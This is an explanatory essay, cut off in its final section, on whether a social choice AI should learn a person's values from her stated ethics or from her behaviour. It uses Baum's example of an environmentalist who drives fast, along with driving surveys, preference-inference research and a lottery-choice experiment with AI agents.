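# How a social choice AI should treat a person whose stated ethics conflicts with her behaviour

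## The problem: an environmentalist who drives fast

A social choice AI acts on the combined ethical views of a group of people, instead of on an ethics that its designers chose. Its designers therefore need a procedure for finding out each person's view. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, described an environmentalist who drives fast, for whom two sensible procedures give opposite results.

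Suppose her autonomous car learns its driving values from her. Its software could record how she drives, in which case the car would travel fast. Or it could use a questionnaire to find out how she thinks she should drive, in which case the car would drive to save energy, which on a motorway mostly means going more slowly. Both methods are technically simple, and Baum thinks there is some case for treating either result as her "true" view. For the same woman, the car's speed would depend entirely on which method an engineer picked.

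### Social choice and its three design decisions

Economists and political theorists use "social choice" to mean turning a group's many individual views into one decision, as elections do with votes and markets do with money. Two proposals in AI ethics have the same structure, though Baum found that people writing about them had barely discussed this. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a superintelligent AI, would have the AI work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is, and act on that. "Bottom-up ethics", a term from Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and colleagues, means that machines learn their ethics from the people they deal with, roughly as children do. The alternative is to fix the ethics beforehand, for instance by building an AI to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings whatever the public thinks of that goal.

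Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, reported that few social choice AIs were in operation and that they were used mainly for research. Practical work had concentrated on the simpler task of teaching an AI the values of one person. Even that task may not be simple, because a person's stated values can conflict with her behaviour, as they do for the environmentalist who drives fast.

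According to Baum, anyone who builds a social choice AI has to make three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to identify each person's view (measurement), and how to combine those views into one (aggregation). A car that learns only from its occupants gives no standing to other people affected by its exhaust or its contribution to climate change, and Baum expects that such a car could drive faster and pollute more as a result. Aggregation can go wrong even when every measurement is perfect. Condorcet showed in 1785 that three voters with consistent rankings can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a cruder aggregation problem. It learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities.

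The environmentalist's case is a problem of measurement, and it would arise even if she were the only person with standing and there were nothing to aggregate. Adding more people doesn't necessarily help. If most drivers endorse driving more slowly than they do, the average of a million questionnaires will still give a lower speed than the average of a million driving records, because averaging cancels errors only when they run in different directions.

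### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's behaviour a revealed preference. The environmentalist could have driven at 60 miles per hour but drove at 75, so they infer that she prefers the faster trip, even with its costs. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, in a survey or an interview. Baum also mentions votes, purchases and brain scans as ways to measure preferences, but the environmentalist's conflict is between her stated and revealed preferences.

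If people had a single consistent set of ethical views, different ways of measuring those views would give much the same answer. Baum's evidence that people are not this consistent comes from research on time preference, which is how much people care about future gains and losses compared with present ones. A 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue covered 41 studies, some based on observed behaviour and others on surveys. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future does not matter at all. A car using an infinite discount rate would ignore the climate entirely. Some of the spread comes from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the measuring procedures. Because the range compares different studies of different people, it is good evidence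 that measuring methods give different results and weaker evidence that any one person is inconsistent.

### Why the AI cannot settle the measurement itself

Baum argues that leaving the problem to the AI would be circular. To find out which measurement people want it to use, the AI would have to measure their views on that question, which means it must already have a measurement. If it asks the environmentalist which source to trust, she may well tell it to trust what she says. If it watches what she does, it may find her overriding the slow setting every morning and conclude that it should trust what she does. A more capable AI could collect far more data about her, but somebody would still have to tell it what counts as getting her view right.

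Human institutions have the same difficulty. Women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them, and an electorate cannot decide who belongs to it until someone has decided who can vote on that question. A procedure meant to avoid imposing values therefore has to start with someone imposing a few, which Mahendra Prasad, who has written on social choice and AI, calls the "democratic imposition problem."

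This matters because social choice was largely meant to avoid imposing the designers' ethics on everyone else. Fairness is one reason to want that, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them and a few programmers have no special right to choose an ethics for everyone. A less noble reason for using social choice is that designers would rather not do ethics and hope to leave it to society. Baum also considers the idea that crowds are wise but sets it aside, because claiming that a crowd gives *better* answers requires a standard of better that did not come from the crowd.

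The environmentalist is a problem for the arguments from both fairness and abstention. Her stated ethics and her behaviour give different answers about how her car should drive, so whoever decides which answer to count decides how it will drive. A designer who tries to pick the better measurement soon has to ask whether the car should be quick or clean, which is the question social choice was supposed to keep designers from having to answer. Baum concludes that the argument from abstention fails and that the argument from fairness survives in a weakened form. That seems right, but the weakening should not be exaggerated, because a designer who must choose between the environmentalist's own two answers has much less power over her than one who never consulted her.

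### What is at stake on one trip

The illustrative numbers below are for a 30-mile motorway trip in a petrol car that gets 28 miles per gallon at 75 miles per hour and 35 at 60.

| | At 75 mph | At 60 mph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Fuel | 1.07 gallons | 0.86 gallons | 0.21 gallons |
| Cost of fuel | $3.75 | $3.00 | $0.75 |
| Carbon dioxide | 9.5 kg | 7.6 kg | 1.9 kg |

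The fuel price is $3.50 a gallon, the American average on 3 December 2026 according to WGMD's *AAA* (2026), which uses the motoring association's figures. The carbon dioxide figure is based on the 8,887 grams per gallon given in the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*.

The assumed 20% loss of fuel economy is realistic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fuel Economy by Speed* (2013) gives an average for 74 tested vehicles of 27.9 miles per gallon at 60 miles per hour, 24.1 at 70 and 20.5 at 80. The midpoint of the last two figures, about 22.3, is 20% below the figure for 60. The modelled midsize petrol car in the department's *Fuel Economy at Various Driving Speeds* loses slightly more, dropping from 45 miles per gallon at 55 miles per hour to 38 at 65 and 32 at 75. An electric car also meets more air resistance at motorway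 speeds, but according to the American government's advice page *Driving More Efficiently*, it is unknown how well these percentages apply to one, because the 74 vehicles included no electric ones.

She pays the 75 cents herself, but the 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide are an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the person who causes it. Her environmentalism is about this harm.

Baum used a different number to show that such choices add up. He cited a 2016 simulation study by Avi Mersky and Constantine Samaras for a 13% variation in the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles depending on their programming. That was the full width of their range, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Revamping EPA tests could lead manufacturers to design more fuel-efficient self-driving cars* (2016) gave as up to 10% better and 3% worse. The two researchers corrected the range in Samaras and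 Mersky (2018), *Corrigendum to 'Fuel economy testing of autonomous vehicles'*, the year after Baum's article went online. They fixed errors in two of their control rules, reran one car with the right number of cylinders, and cut the range to between 3% worse and 5% better. Their study compared rules for adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and did not address how fast to cruise.

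Later estimates vary widely. *Near-Term Impacts of Automated Vehicle Technologies* (Mersky, 2021) estimated that the effect of automation on fuel economy could range from a 46% gain to a 14% loss, depending on design. *Effect of adaptive cruise control on fuel consumption in real-world driving conditions* (Moawad, Zebiak and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 40,500 trips in General Motors vehicles and found a smaller effect. Adaptive cruise control was associated with roughly 2% more fuel use overall, but with savings on trips that averaged under about 50 kilometres per hour.

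The most recent figure is the closest to the environmentalist's choice. In *The Green Co-Driver*, Da Lio, Shakthibala and colleagues (2026) gave 72 people in driving simulators an assistant for an electric car, with an adjustable setting that trades the driver's usual preferences against energy use. At the setting the participants preferred, trips took about 13.5% longer and used about 34% less energy. The saving came partly from gentler acceleration and less braking, and it may not be the same on real roads. Still, the result suggests that her car could use quite different amounts of energy depending on which of the two measurements it follows.

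### What her conflict might mean

At least five kinds of people could have the same driving record and give the same questionnaire answers, and the AI should not treat them all alike.

One of them suffers from weakness of will. She sincerely thinks she should drive at 60 and sets out intending to, but speeds when she is late or the road is empty. Her questionnaire answers then express her ethical view, while her driving record shows her lapses. Another is insincere. She calls herself an environmentalist because her friends approve of it, and a car that followed her answers would be acting on a view she never held.

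A third woman does not know how fast she drives. She would guess 65, so her speed log does not reflect a decision to go against her principles. Showing it to her might change either her driving or her answers. The AI cannot detect her misjudgement from a questionnaire and a speed log unless it also asks her how fast she thinks she drives.

Baum raises the possibility that she thinks *other people* should drive slower. That could be hypocrisy, or it could be a view about traffic in general, such as support for a lower speed limit that she would obey along with everyone else. Baum's questionnaire asks how she should drive, which is the right wording to distinguish her view of her own driving from her view of other people's, but people do not always answer the exact question they are asked.

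The last possibility is that she cares about the environment but cares more about saving six minutes. Then there is no contradiction to explain, and the trip figures show that her speed reveals little about how much she cares. Say she values her time at $20 an hour. Driving fast saves her $2 of time and costs her 75 cents in fuel, so she gains $1.25 before considering the climate. Her choice shows only that avoiding 1.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide is worth less than $1.25 to her, or about $660 a tonne. If she would pay $200 to prevent a tonne of emissions, she would count 38 cents against the fast trip and still drive fast.

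## How often people act against their own stated standards

Baum thought conflicts like the environmentalist's were common, and cited the psychologists Stone and Fernandez. If such conflicts were rare, the designers of a social choice AI could treat her as an exception. Driving is a good place to check how common they are, because researchers in the United States regularly ask large samples of drivers what they think of risky driving and how they drive themselves.

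### Texting and speeding

*2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) analyses 2,699 licensed drivers' answers to the latest annual survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motoring clubs support. About 93% rated texting or emailing at the wheel as very or extremely dangerous, and 28% said they had done it in the previous 30 days.

Those totals alone don't show how many drivers both condemned texting and did it, but only 7.5% of drivers rated it as less than very dangerous. Even if all of them texted, that would leave about 20% of all drivers, or nearly three-quarters of those who texted, who called it very or extremely dangerous and did it anyway. The table applies the same arithmetic to other behaviours.

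| Behaviour | Called it very or extremely dangerous | Did it in the past 30 days | Smallest possible share who did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on a hand-held phone | 90.8% | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Texting or emailing on a hand-held phone | 92.5% | 27.8% | 20.3% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 94.8% | 20.4% | 15.2% |
| Switching lanes quickly or tailgating | 89.9% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| Running a red light | 77.9% | 28.0% | 5.9% |
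| Driving 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61.4% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Driving 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48.4% | 47.6% | 0% |

The two freeway figures don't show how many of the drivers who speed also call speeding dangerous, which could be all of them or none. Finding out would require comparing each driver's danger rating with that driver's own behaviour, which Zhang and Steinbach did not do.

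Drivers are also more forgiving of speeding. In the survey, 83% of drivers thought the people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 mph over a freeway limit, the lowest share for any behaviour, compared with 94% for texting. Speeding is more common than texting, but it conflicts less with drivers' stated views.

An older survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2014 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, does show some contradiction. It asked drivers whether speeding was acceptable, which is closer to an ethical judgement than whether it is dangerous. Of those surveyed, 64.6% called speeding on residential streets completely unacceptable, and 43.5% had done it in the past month. At least 8% of drivers must therefore have sped despite calling it completely unacceptable, which is nearly one in five of those who sped.

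That difference in wording matters for the texting figures too. A driver can believe that texting is dangerous for most people but that she can manage it. In the 2025 survey, 78% of drivers thought they were safer than other drivers, and 60% thought they were better at handling distractions. Many of them must be wrong, but a driver who wrongly exempts herself from a rule isn't knowingly breaking it. The 20% figure is therefore a solid minimum for drivers who do what they call dangerous, but a less certain minimum for drivers who do what they think they themselves shouldn't.

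### Five types of driver

*Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same foundation, provides better evidence on speeding. The researchers held eight focus groups with 58 drivers and then surveyed more than 16,000. They sorted the respondents into five types using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by patterns in their answers. They sorted mainly by attitudes, such as how risky drivers thought speeding was and whether they supported speed cameras. They then looked at how often drivers of each type said they sped.

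| Type of driver | Share of drivers | Outlook | Never speed | Speed sometimes or frequently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Compliance Advocates | 21% | Safe driving is part of being a good person | 35% | 33% |
| Safety-Focused Realists | 14% | The rewards of speeding don't justify the risks | 30% | 33% |
| Principled Pragmatists | 26% | Rules matter, but so does the situation | 28% | 26% |
| Tolerant but Non-Compliant | 23% | Everyone speeds, usually without harm | 4% | 75% |
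| Autonomy-First | 16% | Drivers should choose their own speed | 13% | 55% |

Drivers' attitudes are clearly related to their behaviour. Tolerant but Non-Compliant drivers were more than twice as likely as drivers of either strict type to speed at least sometimes. But a third of each strict type also said they sped sometimes or frequently, although Steinbach and colleagues describe both types as people who do not speed. These strict drivers who speed make up about 12% of all American drivers.

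Some of those drivers may be less strict than their label. The method assigns each person to the type that fits best, even when the fit is poor, and 34% of the Strict Compliance Advocates scored high on a scale of excuses for speeding. The 12% is therefore a rough and probably high estimate of how many drivers hold strict views and speed anyway.

The Principled Pragmatists admit that speeding is risky, but they occasionally do it and have reasons ready. Steinbach and colleagues infer from these drivers' answers that they probably feel the most inner conflict about speeding, though nobody measured their discomfort.

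Principled Pragmatists also resemble the woman who thinks *other people* should drive slower. Steinbach and colleagues asked about a device that slows a car to the speed limit unless the driver overrides it by tapping a pedal. Among Principled Pragmatists, 70% wanted it in other drivers' cars but not in their own. Among all drivers, 40% did, more than the 35% who wanted the device for themselves. The question specified particular groups of other drivers, including young drivers and people with a record of serious speeding, so some respondents may have been thinking of worse drivers than themselves. Still, a designer who learned only that a driver favours speed limiters would not know whether she wanted one in her own car.

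### How drivers justify speeding

In the focus groups, drivers often accepted that people should generally obey speed limits but then explained why their own speeding was all right. Steinbach and colleagues analysed these explanations using the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people excuse conduct that conflicts with their own moral standards. They then turned the excuses into statements and asked the survey respondents whether they agreed.

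The most popular statement, with 59% agreeing, was that people who want to drive at the limit should stay out of the left lane. About 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer than obeying the limit, and the same share agreed that going a little over the limit "isn't really 'speeding'". When they speed, 44% said, they don't go fast enough to worry about dying in a crash, and 30% agreed that nobody actually drives at the limit any more. A man in one focus group said, "If we all speed, they can't catch us."

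It would be unfair to call all of these reasons excuses. A driver who sincerely believes that keeping up with traffic is safer than holding to the limit is following her own safety standard, even if she is mistaken. Another driver might give the same reason when she is really speeding because she is late. Their questionnaires and speed logs could be identical, so an AI would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether they slow down when the road is empty. In the survey, 52% of drivers said they were more likely to speed when there was no traffic, which keeping up with traffic can hardly justify.

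Some people seem to contradict themselves about speeding because they define it more loosely than the law does. On highways with a limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers said on average that speeding began at 78 in urban areas and 80 in rural ones, and only about a third counted 75 as speeding. Many people who say they oppose speeding and then drive at 75 are therefore keeping to their own standard. The environmentalist can't use this defence, because her standard is about energy, and a car uses more of it at 75 than at 70 whatever the speed limit is.

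The driver in Baum's example has a rare reason for wanting to slow down. When drivers were asked what kept them from driving over the limit, 79% chose the fear of a ticket and 72% the fear of an accident. About 35% said speeding isn't the right thing to do, and 6% said it is bad for the environment. But the 6% doesn't measure how many people share her conflict, because drivers were asked about reasons that actually hold them back. A driver who believes she should slow down for the climate but never does would have no reason to choose that answer.

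Drivers' reports of their own self-control also suggest that lapses are common. When they want to exceed the speed limit, 13% said they always stop themselves, 34% often, 39% sometimes and 14% rarely or never.

### Reported and observed behaviour

All these figures depend on drivers remembering their behaviour correctly and reporting it honestly. Steinbach and colleagues also planned a driving-simulator study, which would avoid part of that problem, but in their August report they still described its results as forthcoming.

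Evidence from a different traffic rule suggests that drivers overstate their compliance. American states require drivers to change lanes or slow down when they pass certain vehicles stopped at the roadside. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), more than 90% of drivers said they had done one or the other the last time they passed such a vehicle. The foundation's *Slow Down, Move Over Laws* reports that, in video of real traffic, 64% of vehicles did so and 36% did neither.

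The survey and the video covered different drivers in different situations, so the gap of at least 26 percentage points does not measure how much people lie. It does suggest that they under-report their violations. If drivers also under-report texting, the true share who both condemn it and do it is larger than the 20% minimum.

For a social choice AI, asking people how they behave is therefore a poor substitute for watching them. The environmentalist could misreport her driving as well as her ethics on a questionnaire.

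### Ethics professors

Drivers might be inconsistent because few of them have thought carefully about the ethics of driving, but professional ethicists have thought carefully about at least the subjects they teach. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight moral issues, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother.

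The three groups' views differed most on meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments said that regularly eating the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs was morally bad. Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked whether respondents had eaten meat at their previous evening meal, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

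One evening's dinner is a crude measure, and groups of about 200 could have been too small to reveal a modest difference in diet. It is still surprising that groups 41 percentage points apart in moral opinion did not clearly differ in what they ate for dinner.

Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of the other answers directly. Large majorities of the professors considered it wrong to neglect students' emails and said they answered at least 95% of them. The researchers then sent them three emails that looked like queries from students. Professors with stricter views claimed to answer more of their email, but stricter views did not go with a significantly higher rate of actual replies in any of the three groups. The professors' estimates of their own reliability were at best weakly related to how reliably they replied.

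This result is a closer parallel to the environmentalist's case than the meat result is, because it compares what each person said with what that person did. But when nearly everyone gives the same moral answer, small differences in those answers cannot predict much, and three emails are a small sample of anyone's behaviour.

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, their review of this research, Schwitzgebel and Rust report that ethicists were neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on their stated moral views. So there is little reason to expect that the environmentalist would drive more slowly if she studied more ethics.

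### How closely words predict deeds

Single studies can exaggerate because researchers choose striking examples. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a more typical picture. In *Twenty Years After Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera*, Bamberg and Möser (2007) combined 57 samples on environmental behaviour. People's intentions explained about 27% of the variation in what they did, a correlation of roughly 0.5 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

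Research on environmental behaviour relies heavily on people's own reports, so it has the same problem as the driving surveys. Kormos and Gifford (2014), in *The Validity of Self-Report Measures of Proenvironmental Behavior*, pooled studies that had both self-reports and objective measurements and found a correlation of 0.46 between them, which leaves about 79% of the variation unexplained. Some of the agreement between environmental intentions and reported behaviour may therefore come from people answering consistently on a single questionnaire.

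Correlations also can't show whether changing people's intentions changes what they do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Intentions do affect behaviour, but behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions did.

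In most of these examples people's words are stricter than their conduct. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) shows that the conflict can be of another kind. Participants were told that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse in another cage instead. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. Only 16% of them left the button alone, compared with 34% of a separate group who imagined the situation.

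A utilitarian would say that the people with real mice in front of them behaved better, because fewer animals would suffer, while someone who objects to deliberately harming an innocent animal would say they behaved worse. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. The experiment is a reason not to assume that whenever a person's behaviour differs from her questionnaire answers, the answers reflect her higher standards and the behaviour is a lapse.

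### Where words and deeds agree

Other evidence shows people acting in line with their views. *Do Greens Drive Hummers or Hybrids?* (Kahn, 2007) used the share of voters registered with the Green Party to measure how environmentalist communities in California were. People in greener communities were more likely to use public transport and buy hybrid cars, and they used less petrol. Better buses and shorter journeys in those places may explain part of the difference, but they do not easily explain the hybrid purchases.

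Speeding itself is also related to drivers' attitudes. In *Motivations for Speeding*, a study by the American road safety agency NHTSA, attitudes towards reckless driving significantly predicted speeding, as did age, gender, time of day and day of the week. This fits the large differences between Steinbach and colleagues' five types of driver. A designer who ignored what people say would lose information about how they behave.

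The expense and effort of acting on a standard help explain why people's behaviour matches their stated standards well in some cases and poorly in others. *Green and Greenback* (Diekmann and Preisendörfer, 2003) found in German survey data that environmental concern influenced behaviour more when acting on it was cheap and convenient. Some psychologists explain the whole gap this way, arguing that words and actions express the same attitude but that actions are harder.

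Driving slowly is more demanding than it looks, because a driver has to choose the lower speed again on every trip, often with other cars close behind her. A hybrid, once bought, saves fuel without further effort. Slowing down adds only six minutes to the environmentalist's 30-mile journey, but that becomes an hour a week if she drives it both ways five days a week. She could own a hybrid, vote for the Green Party and drive at 75 without being inconsistent.

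## Following the behaviour

The simplest way to settle the environmentalist's conflict is to ignore her questionnaire. Her car would record how she drives, infer from this what she seems to care about, and drive fast, as she does. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their behaviour, and AI researchers have built a family of algorithms on the same idea.

### The case for watching what she does

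People who favour behaviour point out that the environmentalist gives up nothing by ticking a box to say that she should drive slowly, and she may earn some approval. Driving at 60 adds six minutes to every trip. If she won't spend the six minutes, they would say, her tick in the box is weak evidence of what she values.

Behaviour also covers far more situations than any questionnaire. On one commute she decides how closely to follow a lorry, how hard to brake for a junction and whether to let someone merge. Nobody could write all those questions in advance, and she couldn't answer them accurately, because she makes most of these decisions without putting them into words. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical survey of what AI systems might be designed to follow, adds that a system that learns from behaviour can respond to events in real time and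 uses data it can get.

Following people's behaviour also respects their own judgement. To override their choices, a designer needs a theory of what they should want instead. Following their behaviour avoids this, which is attractive if the point of social choice is to keep the designer's ethics out of the AI.

However, her behaviour is stronger evidence of her values when it involves a sacrifice. If she drove at 60, she would be giving up time for the sake of strangers, which would be good evidence that she cared about the climate. Driving at 75 is weaker evidence that she doesn't care, since she may care about her time more.

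### From shopping to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference theory in the 1930s and 1940s to study consumers without guessing what they were thinking. The theory requires a person's choices to be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, and later buys the other when she could still have afforded the first, no fixed ranking explains both purchases. Inferring a person's preferences from her choices depends on assuming that she chooses rationally.

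AI researchers reached a similar idea through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) instead started with behaviour they assumed to be optimal and looked for a reward function that would explain it. Because there are always many such functions (a reward of zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal), their algorithms needed further criteria for choosing among them.

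The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction that uses a self-driving car as its example, explains why the car should learn her reward function rather than just copy her. It quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A car that had only memorised her speed on every stretch of her commute would have no speed to copy on a new road. If it had learned how she trades time against fuel, it could work out what she would probably do there.

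### How the car would infer her values

No driver always acts optimally, so many later methods assume that people are noisily rational. They choose the better option more often than the worse one, and more reliably when the difference is large. For a choice between two speeds, this gives the logistic choice rule:

P(fast) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(U_fast − U_slow)))

P(fast) is the probability that she drives fast, and the two U terms are what each trip is worth to her in dollars. b measures how reliably she picks the better trip. If b is zero, she is equally likely to choose either trip, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the better one.

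The car's software would first list how the trips differ. On the 30-mile motorway trip, driving at 75 instead of 60 saves six minutes, costs 75 cents more in fuel and emits 1.9 kilograms more carbon dioxide. Let w be the value of her time in dollars per hour and c the amount she would pay to prevent a tonne of emissions. Then:

U_fast − U_slow = 0.1w − 0.75 − 0.0019c

Next, the software would look for values of w, b and c that make her driving record likely. If she drives fast on every trip, lowering c always makes that record more likely, so the software can't find a best estimate of her concern, only a rough upper limit. Without noise, that limit is the value of c at which the two trips would be equally good.

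The limit of $660 a tonne assumes that she values her time at $20 an hour. At $15 an hour, six minutes are worth $1.50, or 75 cents after subtracting the cost of the fuel, and the limit falls to about $390. At $30 an hour, it rises to about $1,180. In each case, her behaviour puts an upper limit on how much she cares about emissions but doesn't refute her claim to care.

The AI therefore also has to guess what her time is worth, and each extra dollar an hour in that guess raises the limit by about $53 a tonne. It could ask her, but then it would be relying on a questionnaire again.

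Suppose she drives fast on 17 trips out of 20. At $20 an hour, $200 a tonne and a b of 2, the fast trip is worth 87 cents more to her, and the rule gives an 85% chance that she takes it. This fits the record exactly, but so does every other combination in this table.

| Value of her time | Carbon value if b = 1 | Carbon value if b = 2 | Carbon value if b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 an hour | −$520 a tonne | −$60 a tonne | $210 a tonne |
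| $20 an hour | −$250 a tonne | $200 a tonne | $470 a tonne |
| $30 an hour | $270 a tonne | $730 a tonne | $1,000 a tonne |

A negative value would mean that she would pay to have *more* carbon dioxide emitted. More likely, she enjoys speed, which the formula leaves out. The positive values are all believable, and the choice between them matters when the car faces a new decision. Suppose it could pay an extra dollar for a cleaner fuel that saves two kilograms of carbon dioxide. At $200 a tonne, the saving is worth 40 cents to her and the car should refuse, but at $730 it is worth $1.46 and the car should buy the fuel.

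More varied data would help. If she slows down when petrol gets more expensive, the software can estimate b, how strongly she responds to a dollar. It can then estimate w from trips that save different amounts of time, and what remains is her concern about carbon. This works only if she notices petrol prices. A petrol car's emissions rise in proportion to its fuel use, so if she ignores the price, the software can't separate her concern for the climate from her concern about money.

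### When the AI doesn't know how she is irrational

The logistic rule assumes that a person's irrationality consists of random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could learn without assuming a particular kind of irrationality. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which is the process, biases included, that turns her wants into actions. The AI sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

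At least three explanations fit the environmentalist's driving record perfectly. She may want to go fast and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to go slowly and be so perverse that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. Or she may want nothing at all and drive at 75 by reflex. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI already knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

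When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and found that this favours silly explanations. An explanation in which she wants exactly what she does takes very little code. They also proved that reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another of about the same complexity. Their argument that sensible explanations are complicated is less formal, and rests on how much detail a program would need about each human bias, such as how strong it is and when it operates.

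Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wants and lapses. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would let an AI infer the rest.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) offers some support for following her behaviour. It describes a Bayesian model that starts with a guess about someone's preferences and revises it after each choice. In simulations, the model's estimates converged on the choosers' true preferences. But researchers who simulate choosers also decide how those choosers turn preferences into choices, and nobody knows how the environmentalist does that.

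*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) comes closer to her situation because it deals with people whose choices come from two conflicting mental systems. An analyst can recover such a person's preferences from her choices if he already knows which option is best for her. The paper suggests that he could know this from an obvious ranking, such as cars ranked by emissions. But the environmentalist's best option is what is in dispute. An analyst who assumed that the slow trip was best for her would have sided with her questionnaire before looking at any data.

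So modest assumptions do make it possible again to infer preferences from behaviour, but in her case the conclusion depends on which assumption the AI makes. If it assumes that mistakes are random, it will treat her regular speeding as a preference, since random mistakes wouldn't go the same way every morning. If it assumes that people give in to impatience, it can treat the speeding as a lapse. Her driving record can't show which assumption is right, so somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

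### A test with lotteries

Whether an AI serves people better by watching them or by taking their instructions is partly an empirical question. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested it by having American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. The participants later made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices from a participant's earlier choices, and another predicted them from the written instructions. The agents' decisions could determine participants' bonuses, which gave participants a financial reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang analysed 267 people, after excluding six whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted in text.

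An agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of her later choices correctly. An agent with instructions predicted 71%, and one that had seen her past choices predicted 74%. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same past choices with a logistic rule, reached 75%. An agent that had seen only two past choices could do as well as the one with instructions, provided those choices weren't from the easy questions.

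Those scores may be closer to the maximum than they look. According to *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), people facing risky choices are only about 75–85% consistent on average.

The averages hide large differences between people. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two did equally well for the remaining 27% (figures are rounded). When Ellis and Huang let participants pick an agent, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Past choices had the biggest advantage among people who often broke the standard rules of rational choice under risk, while the two methods did not differ significantly among people who never broke them.

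Instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people find their preferences hard to describe. When Claude instead wrote the description from each person's first 13 choices, an agent using it scored 73%. This explanation doesn't apply well to the environmentalist's speed, since "drive at 60" is an easy instruction to write, but it applies better to how she brakes or changes lanes.

Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of information. With Claude, past choices and instructions led to different predictions in 25% of cases, and agents given both followed the instructions in 67% of those conflicts. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, conflicts arose in 28% of cases, and agents given both followed the instructions in 49% of them. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this. Accuracy probably didn't justify Claude's leaning towards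 instructions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in each conflict, and the three-point overall lead for past choices implies that they were right in roughly 56% of Claude's conflicts.

For the environmentalist, the experiment's biggest limitation is that it counted people's later choices as the correct answers, which favours behaviour from the start. An agent that predicted she would drive at 75 tomorrow would score a point even if she spent the whole trip wishing she had slowed down. The experiment also concerned lotteries, and few people think they have a moral duty to prefer one lottery to another. Ellis and Huang note that the agents would be harder to judge where people are short-sighted or want to look good, because their true preferences might then be unclear, and the environmentalist could be short-sighted and want to look good.

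### Potato chips and speeding

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who follows the behaviour will refill the bowl, which would be fine if it had held salad, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the chips away.

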